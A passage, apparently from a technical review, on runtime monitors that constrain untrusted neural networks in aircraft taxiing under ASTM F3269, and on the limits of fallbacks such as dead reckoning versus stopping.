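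If neither network meets the requirements, a trusted fallback takes over. The monitor also limits how often it switches between components and can phase one out gradually so that the steering doesn't jerk.

This arrangement follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard for constraining an untrusted component with a separately certified monitor. Certification can establish that the monitor evaluates its formulas correctly, but it doesn't make the network's estimates reliable. Several of the formulas use those estimates, including the ones that choose between the networks. The two papers don't report how many violations the monitor catches or how many false alarms it raises, so its effectiveness can't be compared with the forecaster's.

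The fallbacks that He and colleagues list range from dead reckoning, which calculates the position from speed and heading, to stopping and calling a remote operator. Dead reckoning needs a correct starting position, so if the network had already been wrong for a minute, the fallback starts from the wrong place. Even from the right place, a 1° heading error at 5 m/s shifts the calculated position sideways by about 9 cm per second, or 5 m in a minute. Stopping requires no position, so it is more reliable for an aircraft whose only source of position is a camera that may be wrong, provided that no other aircraft is about to use the runway.
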